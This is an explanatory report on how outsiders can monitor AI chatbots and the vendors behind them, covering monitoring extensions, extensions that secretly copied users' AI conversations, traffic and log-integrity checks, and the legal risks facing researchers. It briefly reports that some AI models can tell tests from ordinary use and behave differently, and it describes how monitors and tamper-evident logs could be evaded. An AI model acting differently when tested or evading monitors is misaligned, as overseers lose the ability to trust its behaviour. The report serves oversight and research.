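Suoja is a family browser extension that monitors ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Character.AI. If it detects something concerning, it shows the user crisis resources and logs the incident to an online dashboard, where a parent can see each child's history. Viridia's *The Guardian* is for the person having the conversation. It adds a note beside worrying exchanges and may suggest a pause, but doesn't block anything or alert anyone else. The Chrome Web Store's *RAI* listing describes a smaller tool that looks for security threats.

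| | Suoja | The Guardian | RAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Manipulation, encouragement of self-harm, violence | Distress, dependence on the chatbot, a weakening grip on reality | Prompt injection, exposed passwords and keys |
| Method | Not stated | Up to three small models | Text patterns |
| Network use, according to the maker | Incidents go to a dashboard | None | None |
| Download size | 25 KiB | 150 MiB | 16 KiB |

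These are the makers' own descriptions, but the download sizes are a rough check on them. The Guardian is large enough to contain small language models. Suoja is far too small for that, so it must either use simple rules or send text to a server for analysis, and its listing doesn't specify which.

None of the three listings gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Viridia says its method produces "fewer false alarms" but doesn't say what it is comparing against. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) publish figures for *AEGIS*, a different program from the dashboard of that name. It blocked all 48 attacks in their own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless actions. However, this *AEGIS* checks agents' tool calls, so the results don't show how well a browser extension would recognise a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

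Outsiders could measure this without the makers' help. A tester could use the browser's developer tools to paste a few hundred labelled replies into a chat page, then count the warnings.

Users have to trust more than the monitor's accuracy. A parent who installs Suoja because they don't trust OpenAI to protect their child has to trust both companies with the child's conversations, because OpenAI still receives them in full and Suoja's software can read them too.

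### The privacy tools that copied conversations

In December 2025 Koi Security, which sells software for detecting risky extensions, reported that one of the most popular privacy extensions was collecting people's AI conversations. A Koi researcher had been asking Claude for advice on a major decision and wondered who else might be reading, so Koi used its automated scanner to look for extensions that could read AI conversations and send them elsewhere.

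It expected to find obscure ones, but Urban VPN Proxy, a free tool for hiding a user's network address, was near the top of the results. The tool had more than 6 million Chrome users, an average rating of 4.7 stars and Google's "Featured" badge.

Koi then examined the code. When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of five other chatbots, the extension inserted a script written for that chatbot. (Koi's report mentions ten platforms but lists eight.) The script replaced the two functions that web pages use to exchange data with servers, so every message passed through the extension first. It copied the prompts and replies, along with the time, a conversation identifier and the name of the model. The extension's background program compressed all this and sent it to Urban VPN's servers, whether or not the VPN was connected. Users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

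The collection began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed a harmless version received the new code without doing anything.

Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher, which offered four products in both the Chrome and Edge stores. The stores' counts add up to about 6.65 million users on Chrome and 1.38 million on Edge, or just over 8 million in total. The number of people whose conversations were collected is unknown and probably lower, since some users never open a chatbot and others may have installed two of the products.

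Urban VPN had disclosed some of this. Its consent screen listed "ChatAI communication" among the data it processed to protect users. Its privacy policy said that it collected prompts and replies, disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes", and shared raw browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated company that Koi identifies as a data broker. But people who had installed the extension before July never saw the updated consent screen.

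In the Chrome listing, however, the developer declared that it did not sell users' data to third parties "outside of the approved use cases". The listings for Suoja, The Guardian and RAI carry the same standard declaration. It may be true for all three, but it is weak evidence.

Urban VPN also offered a basic AI monitor, an "AI protection" feature that warned users who were about to send personal data to a chatbot and checked replies for suspicious links. Koi found that the extension collected whole conversations whether this feature was on or off. A user could therefore have seen accurate warnings without knowing that the extension was copying the whole conversation.

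Google says its staff review every extension before giving it a Featured badge. Koi concludes that the reviewers either missed the collection or did not object to it. Google may also have awarded the badge before the July update and not looked closely again.

The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that Google then removed the badges. The extensions began disappearing from its store a day later, and all four were gone by 18 December. Idan Dardikman of Koi said outsiders could not tell whether Google or the developer had removed them. Microsoft removed its badges but at first left the extensions available, and they were gone from the Edge store by 23 December. By then, both stores had been distributing the collection code for more than five months.

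Koi has a commercial interest in alarming people about extensions, but it published the version number, the extensions' identifiers and the server addresses, so other researchers could check its account.

The Hacker News' *Two Chrome Extensions Caught Stealing ChatGPT and DeepSeek Chats from 900,000 Users* (2026) describes a later case, in which two extensions posing as AI assistants asked for permission to collect anonymous statistics, then sent complete conversations to an outside server every 30 minutes. Microsoft found that updates to the extensions turned collection back on for users who had turned it off. In June, researchers caught two supposed ad blockers reading the AI chats of about 90,000 users, according to Notebookcheck's *Malicious ad-blocker extensions caught secretly reading users' AI chats*.

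### From published code to the installed copy

The maker of RAI links to its source code, so anyone can search it for functions that send data. At 16 KiB, the extension is short enough for one person to read in full. A careful reading could show that the published code sends no data, but not that the store distributes the same code. The listing shows only one user, so the maker may be the only person who has read the code.

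A reproducible build lets other people check that the installed program was made from the published code. They follow the maker's build instructions, and the result should match the installed copy byte for byte, apart from any signature files the store has added. A match shows that the installed copy contains only the published code, but not that the code is safe. Each update needs a new comparison.

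Some projects offer a weaker version of this check. The *Aigis* page on PyPI, the main store for Python software, describes an open-source monitor for coding agents that works offline. Version 2.0.1 has a signed record from GitHub's automated build system. The record links the download to the project's GitHub account, which makes it harder for a stranger to substitute a fake. But users still have to trust GitHub, which Microsoft owns, because the record doesn't mean that anyone else has repeated the build. PyPI also warns that it distributes packages and does not audit them.

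### Permissions and traffic

Each Chrome extension includes a manifest file that lists the permissions it requests. If an extension has access only to the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini websites, it cannot read the user's email in another tab. But Chrome has no separate permission for network access that a user could refuse.

The maker can add a rule to the manifest that forbids the extension's own pages and background program from connecting to any server. The browser enforces this rule regardless of the extension's code, which makes it much stronger than a promise. But the script inside the chat page could still try to send out the user's text by putting it in the address of an image on an outside server and loading that image. The chat page's own security rules might block the image, but an extension with the right permission can change those rules. An update can also remove the manifest rule.

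An extension's permissions show what it could do. To see what it does during a recorded session, the user can run the browser through a local proxy, as cereblab did with Grok Build, and look for requests from the monitor.

The pseudonymous researchers behind qcontinuum, in *Spying Chrome Extensions*, automated this test. They ran extensions in an isolated browser, visited longer and longer web addresses, and measured whether each extension's uploads grew too. They fitted the results to a line:

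bytes sent = R × length of the addresses + b

Here b is the traffic an extension sends regardless of the address's length, and R is how many bytes it adds for each byte of address. They treated an R of 1 or more as a definite leak and checked values between 0.1 and 1 by hand. They flagged 287 extensions with about 37.4 million installations, but acknowledge that some may be harmless, such as a security tool that needs to look up the addresses a user visits.

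The same test works for a chatbot monitor, with prompts in place of addresses. Suppose the tester enters prompts of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 random characters, and the monitor sends 1,300, 2,300 and 4,300 bytes. Then R is 1 and b is 300, and the monitor is almost certainly sending the whole prompt. If it sends 300 bytes each time, it isn't sending the prompts at that point. Random characters work best, as random data did in cereblab's 12 GB test. The tester should also include text that sets off an alarm, since a monitor might upload only the conversations it flags.

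This method works even if the monitor encrypts its uploads. qcontinuum could not fully decrypt the uploads from Stylish, an extension that changes how websites look, but their size grew with the length of the web address.

Timing is a bigger problem, because qcontinuum's scans lasted about ten minutes on average and the fake AI assistants uploaded conversations every 30 minutes. A ten-minute scan started at a random moment would have caught an upload only about a third of the time.

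Even months of recorded traffic could miss code that stays inactive until it receives an instruction. Stripe OLT, a security company, found a hidden collector of browsing history in ModHeader, a popular tool for web developers. The collector was inactive only because one list in the code was empty. According to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026), ModHeader had more than 1.6 million installations, and there was no evidence that any data had left users' machines. A proxy would have recorded nothing suspicious, so it makes sense to read the code as well as record the traffic.

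*AI Chat Shield*, on Product Hunt, describes an extension that watches other extensions for this kind of behaviour. Its maker says it works entirely locally, which a cautious user would also have to test.

### Signed updates

A digital signature on an update shows that the file came from someone with the signing key and that nobody has changed it since. Stripe OLT used Google's signatures to prove that the hidden code in ModHeader came through the official store, not from a counterfeit copy. Signatures help establish who was responsible for an update, but not whether it is safe. Urban VPN's July update, for example, was a genuine release from its real publisher, as far as anyone has reported.

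A signature may not even show that the maker approved the update. Cyberhaven sells software that protects companies' data, including a Chrome extension. On 24 December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee into giving up access to the company's Chrome Web Store account and published a malicious version of the extension (Cyberhaven, 2024). Neowin reported that the company said its signing keys were safe, but the attacker evidently didn't need them. The malicious version could steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, and early findings suggested that AI platforms were among the targets.

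A user can avoid unwanted updates by manually loading a reviewed copy of the extension. The browser then won't update that copy, even to fix security flaws.

### A hash chain with three entries

Someone who accuses a vendor of unsafe behaviour may need to show that nobody has edited the monitor's log since. One way to do this is with a hash chain. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both its own content and the hash of the entry before:

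Hₙ = hash(entryₙ, Hₙ₋₁)

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is too laborious to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The log records how many replies the monitor flagged each day, and the chain starts from an agreed value of 50.

| Entry | Replies flagged | Previous hash | Calculation | New hash |
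|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 50 | 7 × 50 + 4 = 354 | 54 |
| Tuesday | 9 | 54 | 7 × 54 + 9 = 387 | 87 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 87 | 7 × 87 + 2 = 611 | 11 |

Suppose someone later changes Tuesday's 9 to 0 to make the chatbot look safer. The calculation for Tuesday now gives 378, so the hash should be 78, but the log still contains 87. If the forger changes the 87 to 78, Wednesday's hash becomes wrong, because 7 × 78 + 2 is 548 and it should be 48 instead of 11.

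The forger can recalculate Wednesday's hash so that all three entries are consistent. But the final hash will then be 48 instead of 11, and anyone who wrote down the 11 will know that something changed. The user should therefore regularly publish the latest hash or send it to someone else. If no one else has a copy of it, the forger could also delete Wednesday's entry, and the remaining two-entry chain would look valid.

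With only 100 possible hashes, a forger could easily find a false entry with the same hash, for example by changing Tuesday's 9 to 109. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody has publicly shown two different inputs that produce the same one.

Signatures make it harder to rebuild the chain. Aigis signs and checks its log entries with the same secret key, so anyone who can verify the log could also forge it. Yuan, Su and Zhao's AEGIS signs with one key and checks with another, so outsiders can check entries without being able to create them. In both systems, someone who takes over the machine and finds the signing key can rewrite the log, unless an earlier hash is stored elsewhere.

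A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the monitor did not record. If the monitor had been off on Tuesday, Wednesday's entry would have followed Monday's, with a hash of 80 (from 7 × 54 + 2 = 380). The chain would still be valid because nothing in it had changed. Yuan, Su and Zhao acknowledge a similar limit in AEGIS, which does not cover tool calls that an agent makes outside the software AEGIS is attached to.

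If the monitor writes a log entry every hour, even when nothing has happened, a missing entry shows that it was off or broken. The user can also enter a known test phrase from time to time and check that it appears in the log. A dishonest monitor could still record the test phrases and leave out certain real replies, and only a second, independent recording would be likely to expose that.

### Browsers, stores and new owners

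A user who has made all these checks still depends on the companies that own the browser, the extension store and the operating system. Some of these companies also sell AI. Google makes both Gemini and Chrome, and Microsoft makes Copilot, Edge and Windows. Chrome and Edge now include their own AI assistants (Cubbins, 2026, *How one extension hijacked 5 browsers’ built-in AI*). Extensions normally can't read the browser's own interface, so an extension that monitors chatbot web pages may not be able to monitor these assistants.

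An extension that reports dangerous replies from Gemini would need Google to list it, deliver its updates and let it read the page. Nothing in the Urban VPN case suggests that Google's AI business affected its decisions, and Gemini was one of the chatbots whose conversations the extension copied. But outsiders couldn't tell who had removed the extensions from the Chrome store. This is worrying because if an independent monitor disappeared the same way, its users might never find out why.

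A maker can reduce this dependence by supporting several browsers and offering a direct download. A monitor that runs as a separate program doesn't need an extension store, though it still depends on the operating system.

A monitor can also lose its independence when somebody buys it. The makers of Aigis list four companies in AI security and testing that they say were sold in 2025 and 2026:

- Protect AI, to Palo Alto Networks
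- Invariant Labs, to Snyk
- Lakera, to Check Point
- promptfoo, to OpenAI

The list is part of a sales pitch for Aigis as an independent alternative and includes no dates or announcements for the individual deals, so it is weaker evidence than statements from the buyers would be. If it is right, security companies bought the first three. These companies sell to businesses that use AI and may still have good reason to find faults in it. The sale of promptfoo would be the most serious for independence, because OpenAI would own a tool that people use to test its models.

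Open-source licences offer some protection. Anyone can copy and modify Aigis, so if its makers sold it, volunteers could continue developing the last public version. But the buyer would probably get the name, the store listing and the ability to send updates to everyone who had installed it. The volunteers would have to persuade each of those users to switch.

### The people whose conversations are recorded

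The discussion so far has assumed that users install the monitor themselves. When the user is a child or an employee, someone else often installs it, and even a monitor that is completely independent of the AI vendor can invade the user's privacy.

Suoja's dashboard could help a parent whose child is thinking about suicide and would not contact a crisis line. But a teenager might also ask a chatbot what to do about a violent parent, and if the monitor flagged the conversation as violent, that parent might receive the report. False alarms would also add to the child's record.

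The Guardian avoids this by alerting only the person in the conversation. Viridia says its memory contains none of the user's words and fades over time. But a child in danger can dismiss the warning. A compromise might be to tell parents only about the most serious risks, without quoting the conversation, and to let the child see exactly what the monitor reports. The child should also be able to name another trusted adult to receive the reports.

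Employers have good reasons to monitor AI tools at work. Microsoft found signs of the fake AI assistants in more than 20,000 organisations, where they could have exposed source code and internal plans. But employees also ask chatbots about their health, their pay or a dispute with their manager. Running the monitor locally doesn't protect them, because the employer controls the computer where its records are stored. An employer could set the monitor to check only the chatbot's replies and the agent's actions, and delete the rest. That would not remove all private information, since replies often repeat what the user said.

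Browser monitors may also collect information about people who never used the chatbot. The Hacker News reports that Similarweb, which sells web traffic data, collects the prompts and files that users of its extension submit to certain AI tools, and discloses this in its privacy policy. Those prompts and files may include a friend's message or a list of customers that the user wants summarized. The user can read the policy and uninstall the extension, but the friend and the customers don't know about the collection.

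These people have an interest in short records, while anyone investigating a vendor wants complete ones. Hashes can ease this conflict a little. A monitor can keep each conversation encrypted on the user's machine and log only its hash. The monitor first adds random characters to the conversation so that nobody can identify it by guessing its text. If a conversation later becomes important, the user can reveal it with its random characters, and anyone can check that it matches the log. The other conversations stay private, and the user can delete them without breaking the chain.

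## How vendors can block outside monitoring, and what the law protects

OpenAI requires people who register for ChatGPT to give accurate information about themselves. Researchers who posed as 13-year-olds today, as CCDH researchers did in 2025, would break that rule, and OpenAI could close their accounts. A vendor can also block a monitor's software, threaten to sue its makers, or build a product that behaves better during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

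### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude's website and apps. Neither contains an exception for safety research.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account with invented details | Forbidden | Forbidden, and users must be at least 18 |
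| Collecting replies with a script | Forbidden | Forbidden without an API key or permission |
| Getting round safety measures | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reverse engineering the software | Forbidden unless the law protects it | Forbidden unless the law protects it |
| Recording one's own traffic | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Despite the ban on scripts, researchers can run automated tests through the APIs that both companies sell for use by programs. But the API may lack the app's instructions and filters, so researchers need the vendor's permission to automate tests of the chatbot that teenagers actually use. OpenAI's agreement with API customers also forbids them to bypass safety measures.

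The ban on reverse engineering is the rule that comes closest to covering a user with a local proxy, but reading their own prompts in the proxy's log probably isn't reverse engineering. AgentSight came closer to it by searching inside Claude Code for its encryption functions.

Anthropic also forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Almost any critical finding could damage a company's reputation. Anthropic may have had fraud or hateful content in mind, and a court might well refuse to apply the clause to honest research, but a cautious university lawyer would still see it as a risk.

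OpenAI's terms help monitors in one respect by giving users ownership of the replies they receive, as far as the law allows. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that people who donate their conversations are giving away its property. Anthropic's terms do the same, but only for users who comply with them.

### Closing accounts and blocking tools

A vendor can stop a test by suspending the tester's account, without going to court. OpenAI may suspend an account if it decides that the customer's use could harm OpenAI or anyone else, though the customer can appeal. Anthropic may suspend access at any time without notice.

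Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. In one case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted images, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. Replacing the accounts cost him hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

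The risk of suspension can affect research even when no one is suspended. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers choose milder tests or share serious findings only with close contacts. This claim is based on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, which left out anyone the risk had already deterred. They also found that most of this research concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's Llama models, whose open weights let researchers test them without risking an account.

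Technical barriers can be just as effective. A vendor can limit the number of requests, look for signs of automation, redesign a page that a browser extension reads, or make its app reject a proxy's certificate. Many of these measures have other purposes. OpenAI's safety bug bounty pays outsiders who report certain flaws, including ways to bypass its controls on automation and evade account bans, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These reports help OpenAI prevent bypasses that a tester might use to study ChatGPT.

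### The Volkswagen test cycle

Car makers have to show in laboratory tests that their models meet emissions limits. In the American test, FTP-75, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and stops. The pattern is public, so a car's software can recognise it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Volkswagen's software checked signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the full pollution controls when these signals suggested a test, and weakened the controls on the road.

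The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, discovered the difference by accident. According to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that took the measurements, the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could emit little nitrogen oxide (NOx). American diesels seemed a good example because they had to meet stricter limits. The university received about $69,000 for the project, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

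In spring 2013 the researchers fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on city, highway and mountain routes in California. They also ran two of the cars through the FTP-75 emissions test at a state laboratory. The emissions limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
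| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Usually within the limit, but about 10 times over it on the mountain route |

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that car A's emissions were about 50% below the limit in the laboratory, but that it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens.

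The gap did not prove cheating, since road driving includes hills and traffic that the laboratory test leaves out. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars. But they had checked all three for faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions, and car C mostly met the limit on the same roads.

Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014 but did not admit using the software, known as a defeat device, until 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report. According to the EPA, the company confessed only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models. The researchers could find the gap without Volkswagen's help, but getting an explanation required regulators who could keep its cars off the market.

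Researchers have recently reported that some AI models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and can behave differently as a result. A vendor could deliberately produce a similar effect by giving special treatment to a known researcher's account, a university's network address or a published set of prompts.

Researchers can check whether a vendor treats known testers differently by sending the same prompts from accounts the vendor associates with testing and from accounts that look ordinary. If the chatbot gave harmful answers 5% of the time to known testers and 15% of the time to everyone else, researchers would need about 140 independent replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit real customers to send the prompts instead of creating accounts with invented details, but those volunteers could lose their own accounts if the prompts tried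 to get round safety measures.

### Facebook's quarrels with volunteer projects

Social media companies have already tried to stop this kind of research. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021.

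Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. These people were advertisers, who had paid Facebook to show their ads to the public. Facebook also cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but a senior FTC official replied that the order did not prevent good-faith research. Facebook did not sue, but the suspension damaged the researchers' other work because they also lost access to its ad archive and to a tool for studying how posts spread.

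AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, ran a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook owns. About 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded posts in their feeds, and AlgorithmWatch reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and might break European privacy law, since the feeds contained other people's posts. AlgorithmWatch replied that its software discarded those people's data as soon as it arrived.

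AlgorithmWatch, a small nonprofit, took Facebook's message as a threat to sue. It ended the project in July and deleted the data, which volunteers had chosen to share. Facebook denied making a threat. No court ever considered whether Facebook's objection to the project was valid.

Donated chatbot conversations raise fewer privacy problems than social media feeds. A feed consists mainly of other people's posts, while a conversation with ChatGPT normally has one human participant. Researchers still need to remove anything users paste in about other people. But Facebook's main objection would be much weaker against a project that recorded only the chatbot's replies.

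### X's suit against CCDH

The case that did reach a court involved data collected without the account holders' consent. CCDH had used automated software to collect posts from X, formerly Twitter, for reports on hate speech and misinformation. X sued in July 2023. Its claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to Nayar of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in the case.

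A federal court in California dismissed X's suit against CCDH on 25 March 2024 (*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate Ltd*, 2024). The judge wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X wanted compensation for advertising it lost after CCDH's reports. The court found that this loss came from what CCDH had published, and X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

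This reasoning could help anyone who publishes a critical test of a chatbot. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* describes a brief in which the institute and other groups argued that companies should not use contract claims to recover damages for reputational harm. If other courts agree, Anthropic's clause on reputational harm looks hard to enforce against a critic.

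Other courts may not follow the trial court's ruling, because it does not bind them and X appealed. The ruling also leaves open a claim for ordinary losses, such as the cost of repairing a server that a test overloaded.

A critic may also have to defend itself in another country. X sued Media Matters, an American media watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article, and a court in California ordered X to halt the Irish case. In December 2025 a US appeals court lifted that order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

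### American law on computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. A monitor's legal risk under the CFAA depends largely on whether breaking a vendor's terms counts as either violation.

Recent decisions suggest that breaking a website's terms of service usually does not violate the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive for accessing information they are allowed to see is not enough. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal trial court ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles would not commit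 a crime under the CFAA merely by breaking the sites' terms. Their plan was very similar to CCDH's use of fake teenagers.

Consent from users may not be enough if the company objects. Power Ventures, a start-up, logged in to Facebook on behalf of users who had given it permission. Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network address, and in 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing after that. A proxy or browser extension on the user's machine is probably safer because it only records what the vendor's server has already sent to the user. Software that logs in to a customer's ChatGPT account from a researcher's server would be much closer to what Power Ventures did.

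The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. Vendors can still sue, and the policy may not cover research on harmful advice, which is not a security flaw in the usual sense. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

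A researcher who has not broken the CFAA can still lose a contract case. In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken the CFAA by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The expected cost of a lawsuit can also exceed the cost of the research, even when a suit is unlikely. A weekly KBF audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $35 a year. A 2% chance of a suit that costs $500,000 to defend would add an expected legal cost of $10,000, even if the researcher were certain to win. California partly addresses this problem with a law that lets courts quickly dismiss suits aimed at speech and make the company that sued pay the defendant's legal fees.

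### Circumvention and interception

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who modifies an AI app to accept a proxy's certificate might violate this rule. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and one existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

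Researchers asked for a similar exemption to study bias and other harms in AI systems, but did not get it in 2024. The US Copyright Office found that the obstacles they described came mainly from companies' terms and control of accounts, not from Section 1201. This offered some reassurance to people who test chatbots with ordinary prompts, but companies could still use their terms and account controls to block them.

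A vendor may still describe clever prompting as hacking. Longpre and colleagues point out that OpenAI did so when it asked a court to dismiss part of a copyright suit by the New York Times, which had tested OpenAI's model. OpenAI was not suing the newspaper for hacking, but other testers could reasonably have found the argument worrying.

Wiretapping laws matter more for network monitors. US federal law generally lets people record communications they take part in, so users who record their own chatbot conversations are in a fairly strong legal position. Some states, however, require every participant's consent for certain recordings. Parents and employers need to be more careful because they are recording someone else's conversations.

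European law more clearly protects people who observe software on their own computers. Under the EU's Software Directive, someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract cannot take this right away. This right should protect a user who watches what Claude Code does on a laptop, but it gives no access to the model on Anthropic's servers.

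### Promises not to punish researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would avoid suspending their accounts, offer an independent review, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly penalised.

In return, researchers would have to test only the agreed systems, avoid other people's data, report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Both promises would cover prompts that a company's usage policy normally forbids, because researchers can't test whether a chatbot will help plan an attack without asking it to.

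Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues examined, only OpenAI had adopted any part of the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the limits remained unclear. Other companies' protection covered only traditional security problems such as break-ins. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so each could withdraw protection from someone whose findings it disliked.

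In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard promise for companies to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it and waive some restrictions in their terms. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* page, the promise covers attempts to bypass safety measures, which many earlier policies left out. But it applies only to companies that choose it, and the announcement did not name any.

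Bug bounties cover only some AI risks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with including catastrophic risks in its bounties. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* generally excludes jailbreaks, although researchers can apply to join the company's private programmes for some kinds. A bounty also determines only what the company will pay for. A study that showed a chatbot often gave bad advice to depressed teenagers, but found no single fixable bug, might earn nothing and have no clear protection.

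### Article 40 and ChatGPT

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets researchers ask a national regulator to approve them for access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies therefore do not have sole control over researchers' access. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern risks to society in the EU or what the company is doing about them.

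The company has 15 days to object. It may do so if it lacks the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets, but it must then suggest another way to provide access. Article 40 also lets qualified researchers, including those at nonprofits, use data that are publicly visible on the service. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this kind of access. One of its complaints was that X's terms prevented eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

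On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first such decision for an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared that number of monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until around the end of the year to meet the law's additional duties, and could face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it does not.

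The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists the risks OpenAI will have to assess, including effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. An approved researcher might therefore be able to ask how often ChatGPT's filters intervene in conversations about self-harm, which no outside test can measure.

How much data researchers will get is uncertain. ChatGPT conversations are private, so the right to use public data may add little. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI could argue that some of ChatGPT's functions have nothing to do with search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions over the following months.

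The DSA covers other chatbots less fully. Grok faces a DSA investigation, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026), but it is built into X, which the law already covered. The Commission had not designated Claude or the Gemini app when it announced its decision on ChatGPT.

Article 40 also leaves the vendor in control of the data it hands over, even when a regulator has ordered it to share that data. A company could supply an incomplete record, as OpenAI at first did in the Hugging Face investigation. Researchers would still want to check the data against their own tests, but Article 40 does not clearly protect a researcher who opens accounts in invented names.

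### How far the vendors' reasons go

Facebook had good reason to worry about research that collects other people's data. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's quiz app gathered data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app, and the data ended up with a political consultancy. The affair justifies a ban on collecting strangers' data without consent, but it is a poor reason to stop people from recording what a chatbot tells them.

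Security also justifies some limits on outside monitoring. Thousands of automated requests can slow a service down, and publishing a working attack before the vendor has fixed the flaw helps criminals. Rate limits and a 90-day delay before publication address most of these problems. The delay makes less sense for harmful advice, such as a chatbot recommending dangerous doses of paracetamol. Users can protect themselves as soon as they know about the advice, so waiting mostly protects the vendor.

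Vendors also want to stop rivals from collecting large numbers of replies to copy their models. Safety tests such as CCDH's and AgentProv's need only about a thousand replies. A vendor could allow tests of that size and still forbid bulk collection, so the risk of copying does not justify banning all automated tests.

The hardest problem is that people can disguise abuse as research. Someone who wants to build a weapon and someone who wants to test whether a chatbot would help build one may type the same words. If a vendor exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, the person building the weapon would claim to be one too. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

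A vendor that knows which accounts belong to researchers can treat them differently. Longpre and colleagues' other suggestion, an independent appeal after a suspension, avoids this problem because researchers need to identify themselves only if the vendor suspends them. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, advance approval still seems worth the loss of secrecy. For questions about diets, medicines or self-harm, researchers could use ordinary accounts and explain themselves afterwards.

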